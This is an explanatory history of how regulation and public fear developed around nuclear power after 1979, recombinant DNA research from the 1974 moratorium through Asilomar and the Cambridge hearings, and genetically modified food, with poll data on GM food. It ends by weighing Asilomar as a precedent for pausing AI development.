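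After the 1979 accident, the NRC required better training, clearer instruments and regular emergency drills, and it placed at least two inspectors at every plant. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its members. The NRC says these changes made reactors much safer. It is judging its own work, but no American reactor has had a comparable accident since. Plants also became more reliable, producing about 90% of their possible output by the 2000s, up from less than 60% around 1980.

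Public distrust may have helped keep nuclear regulations in place. *Nuclear reactions*, an article on attitudes after the accident, argues that record-low trust in the industry countered the industry's pressure for looser regulation.

Most of the safety gains came from changes to existing plants and didn't depend on stopping new ones. France kept building after 1979 and soon got most of its electricity from reactors. Fear was probably useful when it forced American utilities to fix their control rooms and train their operators. It did more harm in places like Long Island, where it closed a finished plant and left the utility burning oil and gas.

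## Genetic engineering, from Asilomar to modified food

The nuclear industry made its biggest safety changes after an accident. In 1974, a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments although nobody had been harmed. Americans later accepted medicines made with the technique that had worried the biologists, but in 2019 half still thought food made with it was worse for their health.

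### What the biologists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1972 researchers found that an enzyme called EcoRI left "sticky" ends when it cut DNA, and that these ends would attach to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. A biologist could cut a piece of DNA from a toad, cut open a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry), join the two and put the new ring into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divided, it copied the toad DNA too.

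The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object, and later called the idea a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Berg put the experiment off. SV40 had already contaminated early polio vaccine, and the several million people who received it showed no sign of extra cancer. But nobody knew what the virus might do inside a bacterium that could spread from person to person.

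In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signers admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile work. They didn't ask for a halt to other research, though they urged care with animal DNA.

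Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

### The meeting at Asilomar

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to resume work without detailed restrictions. Others wanted tight rules, particularly for research outside their own speciality.

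On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how courts might treat a scientist whose experiment infected someone, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up in charge of the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight and called for a show of hands just before the meeting closed. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Stanley Cohen. Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, complained that he hadn't seen the final wording.

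In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported the agreement that most work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The four levels of precaution ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. The scientists continued to defer a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

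The most original precaution was to use bacteria so weakened that they could hardly live outside the laboratory, which would protect people even if someone was careless. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later set the standard for such strains at about one survivor in 100 million. A spilled millilitre of culture might hold a billion bacteria, so about ten would survive.

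### Cambridge sets its own rules

The NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the meeting and issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. The same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a special genetic engineering laboratory. According to a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople.

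Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the council then extended the halt by another three months and appointed a board of citizens to advise it.

The board had seven members, none with experience of biological research. Cambridge Day lists among them a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. In December they unanimously recommended allowing the research with safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977, after rejecting an amendment from Vellucci that would have banned the work completely (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). Vellucci then voted for the ordinance, making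 the vote unanimous, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

Cambridge went further than the NIH by requiring laboratory technicians, as well as scientists, on the committees that oversaw the research, according to the National Library of Medicine. This didn't seem to deter companies. *From Controversy to Cure* credits the clear rules with attracting the Swiss firm Biogen in 1982. Vellucci came to the opening and declared "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes", a remark that *From Controversy to Cure* takes from a history of the period. The city is now a world centre of biotechnology, and in 2026 actors restaged the hearing in the room where it took place, according to GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026).

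After studying the subject for four months, the seven people recommended conditions, although they had the power to recommend a ban. Their decision can't be taken as a measure of public opinion.

### How the rules loosened

The dispute spread to other cities and to Congress, which debated several bills but passed none. Watson called the original moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

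Evidence then began to settle the question. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. NIH scientists also ran an experiment close to the one people had feared. Under the highest containment, they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978 and continued to relax them afterwards. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for an AI safety institute, the rules placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research by 2015.

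The biologists had tested the danger directly, unlike the people who argued about Y2K afterwards. But their tests covered accidents with weakened bacteria, and gave little evidence about what someone could make on purpose.

### What the polls show

Few pollsters asked about recombinant DNA at the height of the dispute, so the number of Americans who shared Vellucci's fears is hard to estimate. Crowded hearings in a university town are poor evidence of national opinion. In a 1979 survey for the National Science Foundation, about two-thirds of adults thought scientists should not do studies that might create new forms of life, but that wording suggests something more dramatic than a bacterium with an extra gene.

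The best early poll came later, in the autumn of 1986, when the Harris firm interviewed 1,273 adults for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. 52% thought genetically engineered products were at least somewhat likely to pose a serious danger to people or the environment, and 66% thought genetic engineering would make life better for everyone, so at least 18% thought both. The political fight over laboratories had ended years earlier, apparently without most people deciding that the technology was harmless.

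### Modified food

American shops first sold a genetically modified tomato in 1994, and farmers began planting modified soybeans and maize widely in 1996. Within 20 years more than 90% of the country's maize and soybeans were modified, mostly to survive weedkiller or resist insects.

In a 2015 report, Pew Research Center found that 37% of adults thought genetically modified food was generally safe to eat, compared with 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. This was the largest gap on any question Pew asked both groups. Most of those scientists didn't study food, so their answers partly reflected trust in colleagues who did. But in 2016 the National Academies of Sciences reviewed about 900 publications and found no sound evidence that the modified crops on sale were less safe to eat than ordinary ones.

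The table compares Pew's results with an earlier ABC News poll. The questions differ, so only the three rows about health form a trend.

| Poll | Date | Sample | What it asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABC News | June 2001 | 1,024 adults | Whether modified food is safe to eat | 35% safe, 52% unsafe |
| Pew | August 2014 | 2,002 adults | Whether it is generally safe or unsafe to eat | 37% safe, 57% unsafe |
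| Pew | May–June 2016 | 1,480 adults | Whether it is better or worse for health than other food, or neither | 39% worse |
| Pew | April–May 2018 | 2,537 adults | The same | 49% worse |
| Pew | October 2019 | 3,627 adults | The same | 51% worse |
| Pew | Between October 2019 and March 2020 | Adults, by telephone | Whether it is safe or unsafe, or they don't know enough | 27% safe, 38% unsafe, 33% don't know enough |

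Public opinion moved further from expert opinion after the National Academies reported. Many people seem to have been unsure of their view, since a third of those in the last row said they didn't know enough when given that option. Some who answered "unsafe" may also have been objecting to weedkillers or the power of seed companies, which the scientific findings on whether the food is safe to eat don't address.

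Few people mentioned genetic modification unprompted. In 2013 Rutgers University asked 1,148 adults what information they would like to see on food labels that wasn't already there, and 7% mentioned it. When asked directly whether labels on modified food should be compulsory, 73% said yes. Some of that support came from a tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. In January 2015 an Oklahoma State University survey found that 82% supported compulsory labels on modified food and 80% supported them on food containing DNA, which is in nearly all food.

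Vermont nevertheless began requiring labels in July 2016. Food companies didn't want a different rule in every state, and later that month Congress replaced Vermont's law with a national one, which became compulsory in 2022. Companies must disclose "bioengineered" food, but can use a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. Critics said this was a way of hiding the information. The Agriculture Department's original rule also exempted refined oils and sugars in which no modified DNA could be detected.

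The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found in 2018 that opposition to genetically modified food in Vermont fell by 19%, relative to the rest of the country, after labels appeared there. Companies had feared that labels would frighten customers. The finding covers one small state over a short time, but it fits the idea that people worry less about something they can avoid.

### Why one fear faded and the other lasted

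Human insulin, the first major product of recombinant DNA, went on sale in 1982. Diabetics had been using insulin from pigs and cattle, and could see the benefit. Modified maize mainly benefited farmers and seed companies, and shoppers who noticed no difference in price or taste had no reason to accept even a tiny risk. Patients also took insulin knowingly, on a doctor's advice, while most people ate modified maize without being told. In the terms Slovic used for nuclear power, the food risk was involuntary and poorly understood.

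Trust also affected public opinion of modified food. Monsanto, which sold the best-known modified seeds, had earlier made Agent Orange and the toxic chemicals called PCBs. In Pew's 2016 survey, about a third of adults trusted scientists a lot to give full and accurate information about the health effects of modified food, and far fewer trusted food industry leaders that much.

Since 1990 American cheesemakers have used an enzyme from modified microbes. It now goes into most of the country's cheese, usually without a label, and has drawn almost no protest, so lack of choice alone can't be enough to cause alarm. People have to know about the product first, and campaigners may have seen little to gain from attacking cheese. Modified crops combined hidden ingredients, little benefit to shoppers and a distrusted company, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed to the alarm.

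Fear of engineered bacteria was also easier to test than fear of modified food. Biologists could check whether a bacterium infected a mouse. The fear that food will do harm after 40 years is harder to end with evidence, because someone who holds it can always ask for a longer study.

### Criticisms of Asilomar

The scientists at Asilomar were setting rules for their own work. Berg chose the guests, and the 16 journalists had to agree to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely alone, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, says the participants accepted rules because they feared that the government would impose harsher ones. An essay excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility*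 argues that scientists' self-government has led to "reactive distrust" in the long run.

Defenders can answer that the scientists only proposed the rules, while a public agency made them binding on everyone it funded and Cambridge added its own. The proposed rules were also strict enough to delay the scientists' own work and make it more expensive.

The Asilomar organisers kept human genetic engineering and military uses off the agenda. Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* quotes the historian Susan Wright, who thinks they had to do this to protect an earlier decision that the NIH would run a system of voluntary controls. The omission looks worse in hindsight because the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons program, and Cobb says that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

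The usual explanation for the agreement reached at Asilomar in 1975 is that the agenda was narrow, and a second conference there, in February 2025, supports it. About 300 people from many backgrounds discussed weapons, AI, ownership and the environment. They produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only 10% of those present. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that the scientists of 1975 had made a promise, which the NIH could turn into rules, while the signers of the entreaties were asking other people to act. Berg had predicted this kind of difficulty in a 2008 essay, quoted by InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*, where he wrote that a meeting seeking consensus on such contentious views would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation".

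But that is a better defense of the meeting than of its outcome. Somebody still had to deal with weapons and ethics, and postponing them left them to people who had made no promise.

### Asilomar and a pause on AI

People have invoked Asilomar in most recent arguments about slowing AI. In *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, Rogers (2023), who covered the 1975 meeting for *Rolling Stone*, compares the 1974 letter with the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on the most powerful AI systems. He notes, in a passage reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974 genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023), that in both cases a fairly specific worry soon came to stand for many political and spiritual ones. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* draws the hopeful lesson that people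 can direct a technology before it changes their lives.

One objection to comparing AI with recombinant DNA has weakened since 2015, when Grace wrote that leading biologists had started the recombinant DNA pause, while AI researchers rarely led efforts on AI risk. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international system for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a Quinnipiac poll, most Americans also said AI companies should slow down or stop.

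The main weakness in comparing Asilomar with an AI pause is the difference in the money at stake. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) describes an AI slowdown as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. The biologists had a mild version of that problem, since a rival who ignored the pause could have published first, but they stood to lose only some months and perhaps a discovery. In 1975 the technique had no practical applications, the field was small, and much of it depended on NIH grants, so the NIH could enforce the rules by withholding money. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. It would therefore still owe more than $400 billion if it paused.

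There was already a little commercial interest in recombinant DNA in 1975. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that Stanford filed for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the pause. Berg knew by the time of the meeting, but most participants didn't, and Cobb thinks the effort would have looked self-serving if they had. Genentech, which went on to make insulin, was founded in 1976. During the race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new safety rules. This further weakens Asilomar as a precedent for AI, because restraint began to slip within about two years of the meeting, once there was a product to compete for.

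Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before it becomes a business. Some biologists are trying to do that with "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, which people might have no defence against. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had considered such work, joined a call for a moratorium on it. Nobody has built mirror life or sells it, so little would be lost by halting the work.

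The biologists also knew that during their pause they needed to prepare a meeting, define containment levels and design weakened bacteria, and they could resume most experiments as soon as those were ready. AI companies that paused would first have to agree on the conditions for resuming.
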